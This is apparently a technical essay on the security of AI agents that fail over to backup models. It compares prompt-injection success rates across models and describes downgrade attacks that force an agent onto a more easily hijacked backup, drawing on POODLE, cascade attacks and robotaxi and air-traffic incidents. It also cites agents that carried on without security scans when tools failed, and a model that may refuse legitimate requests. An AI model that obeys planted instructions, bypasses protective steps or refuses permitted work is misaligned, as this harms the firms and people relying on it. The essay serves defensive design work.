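The measured success rate falls further below the formula's estimate as the number of attempts grows. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an older Gray Swan benchmark, attacks against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. The formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for 100.

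Persistence can still help an attacker. In the public competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts until the end, with no sign that contestants were running out of ideas. An attack that had worked once didn't always work again on the same model. The outcome is partly luck, so resending an identical email gives the attacker a second chance.

Clustering can also make two tests rank models differently. Suppose one model falls for half of all attempts in 6% of scenarios and for none elsewhere. Its average rate is 3%, and an attacker with 15 attempts gets through in about 6% of scenarios. Suppose another model falls for 2.5% of attempts in every scenario. Its average is lower, but an attacker with 15 attempts gets through 32% of the time. If Luna's weaknesses are spread more thinly and widely than Sol's, Luna could have the better average and still be easier to attack with repeated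 attempts.

### The same model in different settings

Anthropic also tests its models against adaptive attackers, who refine their attacks instead of replaying a fixed set. It does this in three settings: writing code, operating a computer through the screen, and browsing the web. Here are the results with extended thinking on and safeguards off, next to the Gray Swan benchmark:

| Model | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts | Coding, per attempt | Computer use, per attempt | Browser, per attempt |
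|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |

Mythos 5 is close to the top on the Gray Swan benchmark and in coding, yet nearly a third of the browser attacks succeed against it. Sonnet 5 has the worst score of the four on the benchmark and the best in the browser, even though Anthropic ranks it below its Opus and Mythos models in capability. Based on these figures, Sonnet 5 looks like a cheaper and harder-to-hijack backup for a browser agent on Opus 5. But for an agent that clicks through desktop software, Sonnet 5 is about four times as easy to hijack as Opus 5.

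Anthropic's own switch from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 after a cybersecurity flag makes an unprotected agent much easier to hijack in every column. In the browser the rate rises more than eightfold. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, so for a browser agent on Fable 5 the same switch should barely matter, because Mythos 5 is already at 29.7%. For a coding agent, it would raise the rate about sixteenfold. (The coding comparison may flatter the newer models, since the attacker trained on an earlier set of models before Anthropic turned it on the latest ones.)

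Settings that look minor also affect robustness. Turning off extended thinking, the step in which a model reasons before it acts, raises Opus 4.8's coding rate from 7.03% to 17.44% but lowers its browser rate from 31.5% to 17.8%. An operator who turns thinking off on the backup to save time or money can't tell in advance whether the backup will become more or less robust.

The safeguards around the model have the largest effect. In Anthropic's auto mode, one filter inspects what the agent reads and another blocks dangerous actions. With both running in the browser test, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, Sonnet 5 or Mythos 5, and one of 1,290 succeeded against Opus 4.8, so switching from Opus 5 to Opus 4.8 makes almost no measurable difference. But the filters belong to Anthropic's products, and an agent that fails over to another company's model through a gateway may lose them. Using only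 one filter may also be insufficient. In coding, the reading filter alone cuts Opus 4.8's attack success rate to 2.09%, which is still higher than Opus 5's rate with no filter.

### Newer models and open-weight models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a large improvement. On 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, the success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On OpenAI's internal test of indirect prompt injection, the average success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI had continued to scale up its training against GPT-Red, and this time resistance to attacks from people also improved.

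Scores from different cards aren't directly comparable. Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's July card and 27.0% in OpenAI's September card because the later benchmark added attacks from a newer round of the competition. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% therefore don't show that Opus 5 is four times as robust.

Among the GPT-6 models, resistance to prompt injection doesn't consistently rise with price either. In one OpenAI test, an agent on a browsing task finds a message board where what appear to be other agents urge it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-6 Sol complied in 11% of the runs in which it found the board, while the flagship Astra and the cheapest model, Luna, never did. GPT-5.6 Sol had complied in 52%. OpenAI suggests that some of Luna's good scores in a related test on harmful requests may reflect a general tendency to refuse, even when requests are legitimate.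 A backup with that tendency would be hard to hijack but might also refuse to pay real invoices.

Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra all came out after the Opus 5 card, and their robustness can't be inferred from their predecessors'. The Opus line went from 31.5% to 3.7% in the browser in one generation, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same as GPT-5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark.

Open-weight models are attractive as backups because a firm can run them on its own machines, where an outage at the provider can't reach them. In the public competition they were generally easier to hijack than the Claude and GPT models. A later test, LivePI, gives a more mixed picture. Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Total*, a leaderboard with results from May 2026, lists these success rates:

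| Model | Open weights | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Yes | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | No | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | Yes | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No | 29.6% |

The overall rate suggests that a team running its agent on GPT-5.3-Codex would have gained robustness by failing over to Kimi K2.5. But when the planted instruction arrived through a group chat, all five models failed in all 15 trials, according to Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Group chat (n=15)*. The ranking in the table therefore doesn't help in choosing a backup for an agent that reads group chats.

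### Testing the backup in the agent's own setting

A model's price and general ability are poor guides to how well it resists prompt injection. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price, yet 15 of Gray Swan's attacks get through to Terra 30.4% of the time and to GPT-5.5 20.8% of the time. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5 with efficiency, safety improvements* (2026) reports that Opus 5 costs about half as much as Fable 5. Opus 5 is nonetheless more robust than Mythos 5, a model closely related to Fable 5, both on the benchmark and, by a wide margin, in the browser. Size is also a poor guide, since Sonnet 5 resists attacks better than the larger models in its family in two settings and worse in another.

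Published scores don't always help, partly because some developers have published very little. VentureBeat found that Google described Gemini 3 as more resistant to injections than earlier models without giving absolute success rates, and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 didn't break its results down by setting. Other scores are too high to be useful. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reported a perfect 1.000 for an updated version of Sol against known attacks that arrive through connected services. OpenAI dropped that test a month later because recent models had nearly reached the maximum score. The perfect score also didn't apply to OpenAI's coding agent Codex, which still used the July version of Sol under the same name.

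So the operator has to test the backup's robustness in the agent's own setting. For the invoice agent, this means planting instructions in realistic invoices and giving the backup the same tools, filters and thinking settings it would have after a failover. It also means counting every wrong payment as a successful attack, even if the agent's reply doesn't reveal it.

Even if a backup model resisted every injection in a test, it could still be vulnerable to new attacks. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which about 6,000 attempts failed to make an email agent on Opus 4.6 reveal its secrets. Willison thinks this is a sign that the labs' training is working, but advises against using an agent anywhere an injection could cause irreversible damage, since the next attacker may try something new. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, similarly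 says that defenses are getting much better in specific cases, but that preventing injection in general is impossible.

Most firms will test a backup with far fewer than 6,000 attempts. If it has no failures in 100 independent attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is roughly the single-attempt failure rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeds against Sol one time in five. To show that a backup is as robust as Opus 5, which fails 0.2% of the time, the firm would need about 1,500 attempts without a failure. Those attempts would also have to cover many kinds of invoice and many places to hide an injection, because 1,500 variations on one PDF could easily miss the one scenario in 14 where the model fails.

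## When an attacker can force the switch

A backup model that is easy to hijack adds little risk if it runs for only a few hours a year and outages are accidental. But if an outsider can cause the failover, they can choose when the backup runs. Security engineers call it a downgrade attack when an attacker makes a system switch to a weaker option that it still supports. The best-documented precedent is web encryption, where browsers fell back automatically to older protocols and engineers needed several attempts to make that safe.

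### Why browsers retried with weaker encryption

Before loading a secure page, a browser and server agree on a version of the encryption protocol, called SSL through version 3.0 and TLS since 1999. Normally the browser offers the newest version it supports, and the server picks the newest one they share. The protocol authenticates this exchange, so someone on the network can't change the result without being detected.

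Some buggy servers, however, broke off the connection when a browser offered a version they didn't support, instead of replying with an older one. To keep those sites working, browser makers had browsers retry with older and older versions, down to SSL 3.0. Möller, Duong and Kotowicz (2014), in *This POODLE Bites*, call this the "downgrade dance". It bypassed the protected negotiation, and browsers couldn't tell a connection dropped by a buggy server from one cut by an attacker. Anyone who could break a few connections in a row could therefore choose the version.

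### The POODLE attack

Three Google researchers showed in 2014 what an attacker could gain by forcing a connection to switch from TLS to SSL 3.0. SSL 3.0 fills the last block of a message with padding but doesn't specify what the padding contains, so the receiver can't check it. An attacker who controlled the network and could run a script in the victim's browser could exploit this to recover a login cookie, using an average of 256 requests per byte. TLS specifies the padding, which defeats the attack.

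By then hardly anyone used SSL 3.0. Mozilla put it at about 0.3% of Firefox's secure connections, and about 0.42% of the million most popular domains still relied on it in some way. Yet POODLE affected every current browser and most websites, because nearly all of them still accepted SSL 3.0 as a last resort. The 0.3% measured how often Firefox used SSL 3.0 when nobody was interfering, which had no bearing on how often an attacker could make a browser use it.

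### Marking a retry as a fallback

Google's first remedy kept the fallback but had the browser label it. *TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller and Langley, 2015), the internet standard RFC 7507, defines a marker that a browser adds when it retries with an older version of TLS. A server that supports a newer version refuses the connection, since the retry was unnecessary. A server that supports only older versions ignores the marker and connects as before.

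The marker caused very few compatibility problems. Chrome and Google's servers had used it since February 2014, and *This POODLE bites* (Möller, 2014), Google's public announcement of the flaw, cited that experience as good evidence that it caused none. But the marker works only if both sides support it, and many servers rarely get updates.

The marker also doesn't show whether an attack or an accident caused the retry. A network glitch can cause the same needless retry and the same refusal, after which the browser should try its newest version again. Sites that updated many servers one by one had another problem, because a new machine might refuse a retry that an old machine had made necessary. Moeller and Langley's solution was to update the software on every machine before turning on the new protocol version.

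As an exception, a browser may leave the marker out when it falls back from a new protocol version that still causes connection problems, since using the previous version may be better than not connecting at all. This is reasonable only if the older version still protects the user acceptably. SSL 3.0 didn't, and no workaround could fix it.

### Removing the weak version

*POODLE attacks on SSLv3* (2014), a post on ImperialViolet by the Chrome engineer Adam Langley, explains that Chrome removed SSL 3.0 in two steps. Chrome first stopped falling back to SSL 3.0 but still accepted it from servers that negotiated it correctly. Langley called this sort of fallback "a landmine for the future", and removing it stopped attackers from forcing the weak version while breaking only sites with buggy servers. Removing SSL 3.0 completely would break more sites, so it came later.

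Chrome 39 dropped its fallback to SSL 3.0 on November 18, 2014, and Firefox 34 dropped the protocol itself on December 1, according to ImperialViolet's *The POODLE bites again* (2014). The PKI Consortium (2014) reported that the share of the top 200,000 sites supporting SSL 3.0 fell from 98% to 61% in a month. Sites with visitors on Internet Explorer 6, the only remaining browser that needed the protocol, suffered most.

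SSL 3.0 had been obsolete for 15 years, and Princeton CITP's *POODLE and the fundamental market failure of browser security* attributes the delay to incentives. Users notice when a site stops loading, so the browser maker that protects them most aggressively will probably lose market share. A team choosing a backup for its agent is under similar pressure, because customers complain about outages and rarely ask which model answered.

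### The check built into TLS 1.3

Rescorla (2018), in *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, also known as RFC 8446, added a check on the browser's side. If a server that supports TLS 1.3 ends up using TLS 1.2, it must put eight fixed bytes at the end of the random number it sends. The first seven spell "DOWNGRD". A browser that supports TLS 1.3 must disconnect if it finds them, because both sides could have used the newer version. The server signs the random number, so an attacker can't remove the bytes unnoticed. (The check gives no protection with static RSA, an older way of exchanging keys that lacks this signature.)

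This time the compatibility problems came from middleboxes, devices between browser and server that inspect or filter traffic. Many of them mishandled TLS 1.3 connections, so the designers let the new version imitate the opening messages of TLS 1.2, partly by sending dummy messages. This is inelegant, but it gets connections through without giving up any security.

Rescorla's revision of July 2026 bans using SSL, TLS 1.0 or TLS 1.1 "for any reason" and recommends against any retry with an older version. Moeller and Langley's marker is obsolete because RFC 8996 withdrew TLS 1.0 and 1.1, leaving almost no use for it.

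### How outsiders can influence an agent's failover

Rescorla's definition of downgrade protection is also a good test for agents. Under it, the two sides of a connection should end up with the settings they would have chosen "in the absence of an attack". For an agent, this would mean that an attacker can't change which model does the work. Failover software that reacts only to an error fails the test because a forced error looks like an accidental one.

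Anthropic's safety fallback is probably the easiest failover for an attacker to influence, because text in a file, a search result or stored memory can trigger it, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*. A POODLE attacker had to control the victim's network, but here an attacker may only need to write something the agent reads. Switching back by hand may not help, because the safeguards can trigger again while the flagged request is still in the conversation. However, Anthropic chooses the backup, not the attacker, and Opus 4.8 is far from the weakest model available.

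An attacker could also force a switch by overloading the provider or using up the firm's quota or budget. Few attackers could overload a large provider, but a firm's quota is much smaller. *The Detour Is the Danger* gives the example of an attacker who controls another application on the same quota and uses up the shared allowance, so that the agent's security scans fail. The same could happen to a quota for model calls. If the agent answers the public, the attacker doesn't need access to another application, because every incoming message uses some of the firm's quota and budget. Using up the quota forces a switch only if the software responds to rate limits by changing models, as LiteLLM does.

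The browser fixes only partly carry over. Moeller and Langley's marker works because the server is available to show that the retry was unnecessary. Similarly, the invoice agent's software could try the primary again just before each payment and block the backup from paying if the primary responds. This would catch a switch caused by one brief timeout, but not one caused by a sustained overload, because the primary really is unavailable during an overload, even if an attacker caused it.

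To defend against a sustained overload, the firm can do what Chrome did and remove the automatic switch to the weak option. An attacker can then stop the agent but can't make it switch models. After Chrome's change, anyone able to break users' connections could still keep them off a site but could no longer read their cookies. Similarly, an attacker could delay the invoice agent's payments but couldn't use the outage to get a more easily fooled model to redirect them.

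### Average risk and the weakest backup

Suppose the invoice agent runs on Opus 5 and fails over to GPT-5.6 Luna. In Anthropic's comparison on Gray Swan's attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 43.9% against Luna. If the primary is available 99.5% of the time, the backup runs for about 44 hours a year. With accidental outages, and attacks that arrive at random times, the average risk is

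0.995 × 2.0% + 0.005 × 43.9% ≈ 2.2%.

The backup adds only 0.2 percentage points, which most firms would accept for 44 more hours of service. But if the attacker can force the switch and keep it in place for all 15 attempts, the relevant figure is 43.9%, however rarely the backup runs otherwise.

Between these extremes, the risk depends on how likely the attack is to meet the backup. If that probability is *f*, the risk is 2.0% + *f* × 41.9%:

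| Chance that the attack meets the backup | Risk of a successful attack |
|---|---|
| 0.5% (accidental outages only) | 2.2% |
| 5% | 4.1% |
| 10% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 100% (the attacker controls the switch) | 43.9% |

An attacker who manages to force the switch one time in 20 therefore doubles the risk. The average can also be too low even if nobody forces a switch. Outages at large providers are public, so an attacker could wait for one instead of attacking at a random time.

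The 43.9% is an upper figure for this pair of models on this benchmark. Claude Code, for example, returns to the primary with the next message after an outage, so an attacker would have to force the switch repeatedly to make all 15 attempts. The gap also depends on the test. According to the OpenAI figures that TechRepublic reports, a firm running Sol would lose nothing if an attacker forced it onto Luna.

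In a longer chain, the relevant figure is the highest attack success rate among the models the attacker can reach. Adding a backup to the end of the chain reduces downtime but can never lower that rate, and may well raise it, since the last backup is often the one a team has tested least.

### What attacks on model cascades measured

*When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) provides experimental evidence that an attacker can exploit the weaker model in a group. The paper studies cascades, which save money by giving each question to a cheap model first. A small decision model then accepts the answer or passes the question to a stronger model. A fallback chain starts with the strong model, but in both designs a weaker model sometimes answers in place of a stronger one.

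Sun and colleagues optimized text against the cheap model and the decision model together, then added it to the questions. Across nine datasets and 33 cascades, this cut accuracy by up to 84.6%. A version designed to waste money raised the token cost (a measure of how much text the models process) by up to 148.9%.

When an attacker altered the questions, one cascade's accuracy fell from 78% to 21%. The strong model alone fell only from 76% to 63% on the same questions, but the cascade rarely passed questions to it because the decision model now accepted the weaker model's wrong answers. The decision model's accuracy dropped from 86.5% to 18%.

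These results are for an attacker with full access to the models. The effect was smaller when the researchers reused the same kind of text on commercial models they couldn't inspect. One such cascade fell from 93.5% to about 75%, while its strong model alone fell from 94.5% to about 88%. Filters helped but had drawbacks. At its strictest setting, one filter stopped 79% of the attacks but also interfered with 45.5% of harmless questions.

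Sun and colleagues also derive how much extra error a cascade makes compared with its best model. Each weaker model adds the share of questions it handles multiplied by how much worse it does on them than the strongest model would. An attacker can increase both factors. In the invoice example, the backup normally runs 0.5% of the time, and forcing the switch raises that share to 100%.

*RerouteGuard* (2026) tests attacks on routers, which choose a model before any model has answered. On a set of math problems, one attack raised the share of questions that a router sent to the strong model from 50% to 70.2%. This raises costs without weakening the answers, but it could force a switch if the agent moves to a cheaper model when it reaches a spending limit. The paper also tests attacks that push questions to the weak model.

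Both studies support the worry about safety fallbacks more than the worry about outages. A safety classifier, like a router, selects which model answers based on the text it receives. An ordinary fallback chain responds to error codes and timeouts, which an attacker can't easily cause through wording alone. The cascade experiments also used tasks such as classifying headlines and answering questions, not agents with access to a bank account.

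### Whether forced failover is rare

An operator could fairly object that there is little evidence of criminals forcing the switch in practice. The studies of cascades, routers and failing tools are laboratory tests, which show that such attacks are possible but not how often they happen. A criminal can also send the same doctored PDF to thousands of firms with less effort than it takes to disrupt one firm's primary model. Google researchers discovered POODLE, and neither their advisory nor Mozilla's announcement mentions a real attack.

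On the other hand, some switches are easy to cause by accident, as testers did when they ran Fable 5 on ProgramBench. A lack of reported attacks is also weak evidence, because a forced switch leaves the same notice or log entry as an accidental one. A firm would have to investigate its outages to tell the difference.

*The Detour Is the Danger* compares deliberate and accidental faults most directly. The researchers ran agents on seven models through file, upload and database tasks and made some of the tools fail. When they targeted a protective step, such as a backup or a security scan, the agent went on without the protection in 41 of 249 runs, or 16%. With random faults, this happened in 9 of 247 runs, or just under 4%. In 39 of those 50 cases, the agent still completed the task. Part of the gap is presumably because random faults often miss the protective step, but real attackers would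 also choose their targets. The faults were in tools rather than models, so the percentages don't apply to failover between models. Still, the experiment suggests that a firm's experience of ordinary outages will lead it to underestimate the harm from deliberate ones.

An attacker's incentive to force a switch also depends on how much less robust the backup is than the primary. On Gray Swan's attacks, moving an agent from Sol to Luna roughly doubles the attacker's chance of success, so forcing that switch may not be worth the trouble. Moving it from Opus 5 to Luna multiplies the chance by 22. As primary models become more robust, attackers gain more by forcing a switch, so a firm that upgrades only its primary can't assume forced failovers will stay rare.

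## When stopping is safe and when it causes harm

Removing the automatic switch to a weak backup helps a firm only if its agent can stop without doing damage. A train can wait at a red signal, but an airliner over the Atlantic has to keep flying. Many agent tasks fall between these cases, because stopping does harm only at some points in the work. An automated car has the same problem, since it can usually stop somewhere safe but may have to drive there first.

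### Getting to a safe stop

SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary for automated driving, calls the goal a minimal risk condition. Stanford CIS (2022), a law school center, explains that the term covers where a vehicle stops, and what it does while stopped, when a trip "cannot or should not be continued". The name is misleading. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the condition is only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and the remaining risk need not be minimal.

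Where a vehicle should stop depends on the road and the fault. *Minimal risk condition*, a definition from the British standards body BSI, gives two examples. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder, brake gently and turn on its hazard lights. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar, a laser sensor that measures distance, might halt on the spot. Stopping in a fast lane would be dangerous, and the car's sensors still work well enough for it to reach the shoulder. The shuttle can't properly detect what is ahead, so stopping immediately is safer.

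The drive to the stopping place is called a minimal risk maneuver. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021 according to the United Nations, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's help. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the system must be able to stop the car. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, amendments in force since January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added provisions for lane changes and minimal risk maneuvers. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) sets minimum requirements for the two simplest maneuvers, a straight stop and a stop within the lane.

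Even a straight stop needs working brakes, so part of the car has to keep functioning after a fault. ISO 26262 calls this emergency operation, which lasts from the reaction to the fault until the car reaches a safe state. The standard's guidelines, ISO (2018), also discuss a tolerance time, the longest the car can run this way without unreasonable risk. A steering system on its last working computer may be safe enough for the minute it takes to reach the shoulder, but not for the rest of the trip.

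Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, ranked faults by how much driving ability the car still had, which limited where it could stop. A car with a trivial fault kept working until the end of its shift. A car with a tolerable fault finished its trip under stricter limits and returned for repair. A car with a more serious fault pulled over. If the main driving system partly failed, a secondary system steered the car clear of intersections as it slowed down. If the main system failed completely, the car stopped quickly in its lane.

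### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped within two seconds. It stood still for less than a tenth of a second, then started to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

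Cruise designed its cars to pull out of traffic after many collisions and to stay where they were after others. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) explains that the response depended on what the car had hit, on which side and how severely. In this case, the software should have kept the car still, but it misclassified the impact as a side collision and directed the car to pull over.

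The engineering firm Exponent traced the mistake in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. Just before the impact, the pedestrian was so low and close that the car's lidar could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. The car was also already in the outermost lane, where the pull-over was meant to take it, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so a system that changes its behavior only when a component breaks would not have reacted.

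A different safety mechanism stopped the dragging. The woman's body made one rear wheel turn out of step with the others, the software treated this as a fault in the car, and the car slowed to a halt. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and wrote an update that would have kept the car stationary in this crash. The update never had a long trial in driverless service. Cruise had ceased operations by the time NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, closed its investigation (*ODI Resume*, 2025).

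More generally, Koopman wants a car to wait briefly for remote staff before it moves after a collision. Cruise's staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman suspects that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic had pushed the designers to get the car moving quickly. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

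Pulling over is meant to reduce risk, but it is still an action that relies on the car's information about its surroundings. That information is especially likely to be wrong right after a collision.

### Waymo in the San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. The robotaxi company Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. In some cases a car also sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

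They also worked for the first few hours of this outage. Waymo (2026) told the California regulator that signals began failing around noon, but that requests did not far exceed the usual volume until about 5 p.m. Remote staff then fell behind, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for them. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which, by the regulator's definition, the car couldn't proceed without outside help. The figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis given by SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, is evidently the number of stops, not cars. Over 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Not all of them happened at dark signals, and Waymo argues that ordinary congestion caused some of them. The cars also successfully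 crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

Each waiting car was probably in little danger, but it was in other people's way. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters heading to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stanford CIS observed that some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so clearing the streets could mean moving particular cars first, which is hard if the system treats each car as independent.

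Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. At a hearing in March 2026, a Waymo representative said "we did not perform well in that regard", as KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports. But the company wouldn't tell the city how many remote operators it has per car, which makes it hard to judge whether these changes would be enough in a larger outage.

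Koopman's advice to wait for remote help is compatible with Waymo's experience of doing so. After a collision, one car needs help and a person can answer in seconds. In a blackout, hundreds of cars need help at once, and waiting indefinitely is no longer safe. A system that waits for help needs a time limit, a safe action to take when the limit runs out, and enough staff to respond when all requests arrive at once.

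### UK air traffic control in August 2023

Britain's air traffic service, NATS, uses a system that converts airlines' flight plans into a form its controllers can use. On August 28, 2023, a busy public holiday, the system received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Within about 20 seconds, both the system and its backup had shut down.

According to the CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the software had to find the point where the flight would leave UK airspace. It rejected two candidates because they weren't in the airline's original plan, only in a longer version produced by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization. The next candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the software placed the plane's exit from UK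 airspace long before its entry.

The system disconnected itself, as designed, rather than send controllers data that looked corrupt. The backup took over, received the same plan, made the same mistake and disconnected too. This was a common-mode failure, because the same input caused both systems to fail.

Staff then had to type in flight plans by hand. They could enter about 60 an hour, while the automatic system typically handled 800 an hour in a busy period. NATS therefore limited departures, which kept planes on the ground until controllers could handle them, but planes already in the air still needed a working service.

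The shutdown did protect people from physical harm, since no safety incidents resulted from it. But the automatic system was down for six hours, which affected over 700,000 passengers and others, and the total cost was probably £75 million to £100 million, according to the review.

Withholding the bad data was right, but one confusing plan shouldn't have stopped all the others. Ideally, the software would have set that plan aside for a person and continued with the rest. NATS argues, however, that the system couldn't reject the plan without a clear understanding of it. According to NATS's investigation report, the system recorded that it had entered maintenance mode but not which plan was responsible, so engineers couldn't just remove that plan from the queue. The report also found that the manufacturer had inadvertently left out logic that would have dealt with the problem, and that calling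 the manufacturer sooner would probably have shortened the outage.

Airport Technology reported that NATS first added filters to catch similar flight plans and an instruction for restarting the system quickly. NATS then corrected the software on the night of September 18.

### What a sudden stop leaves behind

Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause harm even when nothing physical is in motion. If an agent pays invoice 35 but stops before recording the payment, anyone who trusts the firm's records will pay the invoice again.

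Or suppose an agent is moving 200,000 customer records to a new database and stops after 120,000. The harm depends on when the company planned to switch its website to the new database. If the website has already switched, the 80,000 customers whose records haven't been moved can't log in. If it still uses the old database, customers notice nothing and the agent can finish later.

Stopping can cause harm even when an agent leaves no work half done. If a clinic's agent for answering patients' messages stops one evening, a patient might write that her chest feels tight and nobody might read her message.

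Software engineers have three standard techniques for the payment and database problems, and none of them needs a language model.

A checkpoint is a saved record of progress from which a later run can continue. If the invoice agent's software writes "paid" only after the bank replies, a failure just before the reply leaves no record of the payment. It is better to make one entry before sending the order and another after the bank confirms it. After a failure, an invoice with no entries is untouched, one with both is paid, and one with only the first is uncertain, so staff have one invoice to investigate instead of 60. The software should store these entries itself and not rely on the model's conversation history, which may be incomplete after compaction.

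Some operations are "idempotent", meaning they are safe to repeat. Setting a supplier's phone number to the same value twice does no harm, but adding €500 to a balance twice does. A payment becomes safe to repeat if every order has a unique reference and the bank ignores a second order with the same one. The software should derive the reference from the invoice, because a model that tries again may generate a new reference, and the bank would then treat the order as a new payment. Some payment services keep references for only a day or so, so an order from Friday could go through twice if the agent repeats it on Monday.

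A compensating action undoes an earlier step with a new one, such as by cancelling an order or restoring an old address. A single database can usually discard a group of unfinished changes automatically. A task that spans a bank, a mailbox and an accounting system has no such mechanism, so its designers have to work out how to reverse each step. Some steps, such as emailing a supplier, can't be reversed, so it makes sense to put them as late as possible.

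Cleaning up can also make things worse, as Cruise's pull-over did. If the software mistakenly treats the payment for invoice 35 as failed and sends a replacement under a new reference, the cleanup causes the double payment it was meant to prevent. When the state of a task is uncertain, the software should check it before acting.

### A stop procedure for the invoice agent

The invoice agent needs its own emergency mode, in which ordinary software can still check a payment's status, save a record and alert someone when the model is unavailable. With those functions, the firm can stop the Friday run as follows. The time limits are only examples.

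1. The software locks the payment tool so that no new order can go out. It also discards any late answer from the primary model, since a request that timed out may still produce one.
2. It waits up to two minutes for the bank's reply about invoice 35.
3. If no reply comes, it looks up the order at the bank by its reference. If the bank confirms the payment, the software marks the invoice as paid. If the bank has definitely rejected the order, the invoice goes back to the unpaid list. After any other result, including "not found", the invoice stays marked as uncertain, because the bank may still be processing the order.
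4. It saves a checkpoint with the 34 paid invoices, the status of invoice 35, and the 25 untouched invoices with their due dates.
5. It sends this list to a named person, along with the reason for the stop. If that person doesn't acknowledge it within 30 minutes, the software alerts someone else.
6. The person decides which invoices can't wait until Monday, checks the bank details and pays those by hand. They record each payment in the same system the agent uses.
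7. When the primary model is available again, the software checks invoice 35 once more. It then reloads the list of unpaid invoices, unlocks the payment tool and lets the agent continue with the next one. If invoice 35 is still uncertain, the agent leaves it to a person.

If the outage lasts ten minutes and the bank has confirmed invoice 35, the agent can probably resume without asking anyone. After a weekend-long outage, a person should approve the restart, because a colleague may have paid a supplier through the bank's website without recording it.

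The procedure is different if a single invoice causes the trouble. Suppose a security report attached to an invoice trips a safety classifier while the primary model is working normally. The software should set that invoice aside for a person and let the primary continue with the next one in a fresh conversation, so that the flagged text doesn't trigger the classifier again. This also prevents an outsider from halting the whole run with one PDF. But if three invoices in a row cause trouble, the invoices may not be the cause, and the software should stop the run.

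A firm can test this by interrupting a trial run after every step, including between sending an order and recording the reply. After each restart, the agent should finish with every invoice paid exactly once. The firm should also test the alert on a Friday evening, because a test during working hours won't show whether anyone reads the mailbox outside them.

### Tasks with and without a cheap safe state

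With this procedure, the payment run has a cheap safe state. It still has a time limit, because stopping on Friday may cost nothing if the invoices are due in two weeks, and quite a lot if one of them pays for Saturday's delivery. Other tasks vary more:

| Task | What a sudden stop can leave | Safe state | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a report | An unfinished draft | The saved draft | Until the deadline |
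| Paying invoices | One uncertain payment | Payments locked, uncertain one flagged | Until the first urgent due date |
| Moving a database | Records split between two systems | Website still on the complete old database | Until the company needs to retire it |
| Answering patients | Unread urgent messages | Staff reading the messages | As long as staff can keep up |
| Containing a cyberattack | An intruder still active | Affected machines disconnected | As long as the business can do without them |

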